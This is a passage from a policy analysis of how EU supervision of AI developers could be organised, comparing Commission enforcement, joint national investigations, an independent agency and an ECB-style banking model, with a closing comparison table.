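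The Court has since allowed EU agencies stronger powers. In 2014 it upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets agency, to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court found the agency's discretion limited enough to be lawful because the legislation specified when it could act and whom it had to consult. The same agency also supervises credit rating agencies and fines them according to a schedule set out in law.

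Some of the AI Office's work would easily pass this test. An agency could decide whether a developer had reported an incident on time, or whether a model's training had exceeded 10^25 operations. It is less clear whether an agency could decide that a remaining risk is acceptable, or order the recall of a model that millions of people use. Lawmakers would have to write precise conditions for such orders, which is difficult for a technology whose dangers are still changing.

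An AI agency could test a model and recommend a restriction, leaving the final decision to the Commission. EU medicines law already divides powers this way. The European Medicines Agency evaluates a drug and gives an opinion, and the Commission takes the formal decision but must explain in detail any departure from that opinion. Under the same rule for AI, the Commission could still give in to political pressure, but it would have to explain publicly why it rejected the agency's recommendation.

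Critics can reply that independence from politicians does not protect an agency from companies' influence. A small technical body would deal with the same few developers every week and hire from the same pool of people as they do. It would also take a long time to build. The Commission proposed an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2021, and its direct supervision of up to 40 financial groups is due to start only in 2028, a delay that would span several generations of frontier models. Rules on instructions, dismissals and later employment, like those for national competition authorities, could protect the existing AI Office much sooner, though its staff would still work for the Commission.

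### The banking model

Banking supervision combines a central decision-maker with national staff. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, just over a hundred groups that hold most of the sector's assets. A bank usually qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets, but it can also qualify because of its importance to a national economy. National authorities supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's oversight, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them to ensure consistent standards.

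Each large bank has a joint supervisory team, led by an ECB official, with members from both the ECB and the countries where the bank operates. The team follows the bank continuously and prepares decisions for a supervisory board that includes the national supervisors. The decision is then adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. When the ECB has the final say, the EU courts also review the national steps that led to its decision, which avoids the uncertainty over courts in Snoep's third option.

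If AI were overseen this way, the AI Office would lead a permanent team for each leading developer. A Spanish member could bring evidence from employers in Seville, and an Estonian member could test whether the safeguards on the developer's model work in Estonian. National authorities would learn how the model behaves instead of waiting for the office to decide which information is relevant to them. If each member state contributed two people, these 54 would outnumber the 36 in the office's evaluation unit. The compromise text of February 2026 allowed the office to appoint national experts if their authority agreed.

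A power like the European Central Bank's to take over the supervision of smaller banks from national authorities would also be useful in AI supervision. If the Irish authority ignored an employer that let a hiring tool reject applicants without human checks, the AI Office could take the case. The safeguard procedure does not cover such cases.

Two features of the banking system would be hard to copy. The EU treaties expressly allow governments to give supervisory tasks to the ECB, and they protect its independence. They have no such provision for AI, so the AI Office would lead these teams as part of the Commission, which has other interests. Banks also pay annual fees for their supervision. The AI Office can now recover its costs only if it finds an infringement. A similar annual fee for frontier developers would remove that condition, but it would need new legislation.

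The practical objection is that most national authorities don't have two specialists to spare, and sending them to Brussels would weaken supervision of domestic hospitals and employers that use AI. In 2016 the EU's Court of Auditors warned that the ECB relied too heavily on staff from national supervisors. Starting with teams for three or four developers, and using fees to pay for replacements at the national authorities, could reduce the strain.

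### Comparing the designs

The table shows the designs' likely effects on AI supervision. Only the first two have been tried in digital markets in a form close enough to offer some evidence, and that record is short.

| Design | Divergence | Forum shopping | Capture | Gaps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cases for the Commission | Lowest | Little, apart from disputes over the threshold | Harder for one country or firm, but worth more to whoever succeeds | Easier to trace faults across products and models; a declined case may go nowhere | Fast for priority cases, slow if staff are short |
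| Joint national investigations and decisions | Lower within a team, though courts may differ | Slightly less | Members can notice each other's leniency | Remain where nobody volunteers | Slower to organise, with less duplicated work |
| Independent agency | Low where it can decide | Little | Less exposed to politicians, still exposed to companies | Possible where the law cannot give it discretion | Years to set up |
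| Banking model | Low for the largest developers | Little for the largest developers | Mixed teams make hidden favours harder | Central body can take over neglected cases | Good knowledge from the start, more steps before a decision |

Some parts of these proposals could be combined. A joint team could work for an independent agency as well as for the Commission, and a duty to announce new investigations would be useful under any design that keeps national enforcers. It is harder to reconcile exclusive powers for the AI Office with a national right to act when the Office does not. Lawmakers would have to decide how long a national authority must wait before acting alone, and four months is a long time if a product is hurting people.
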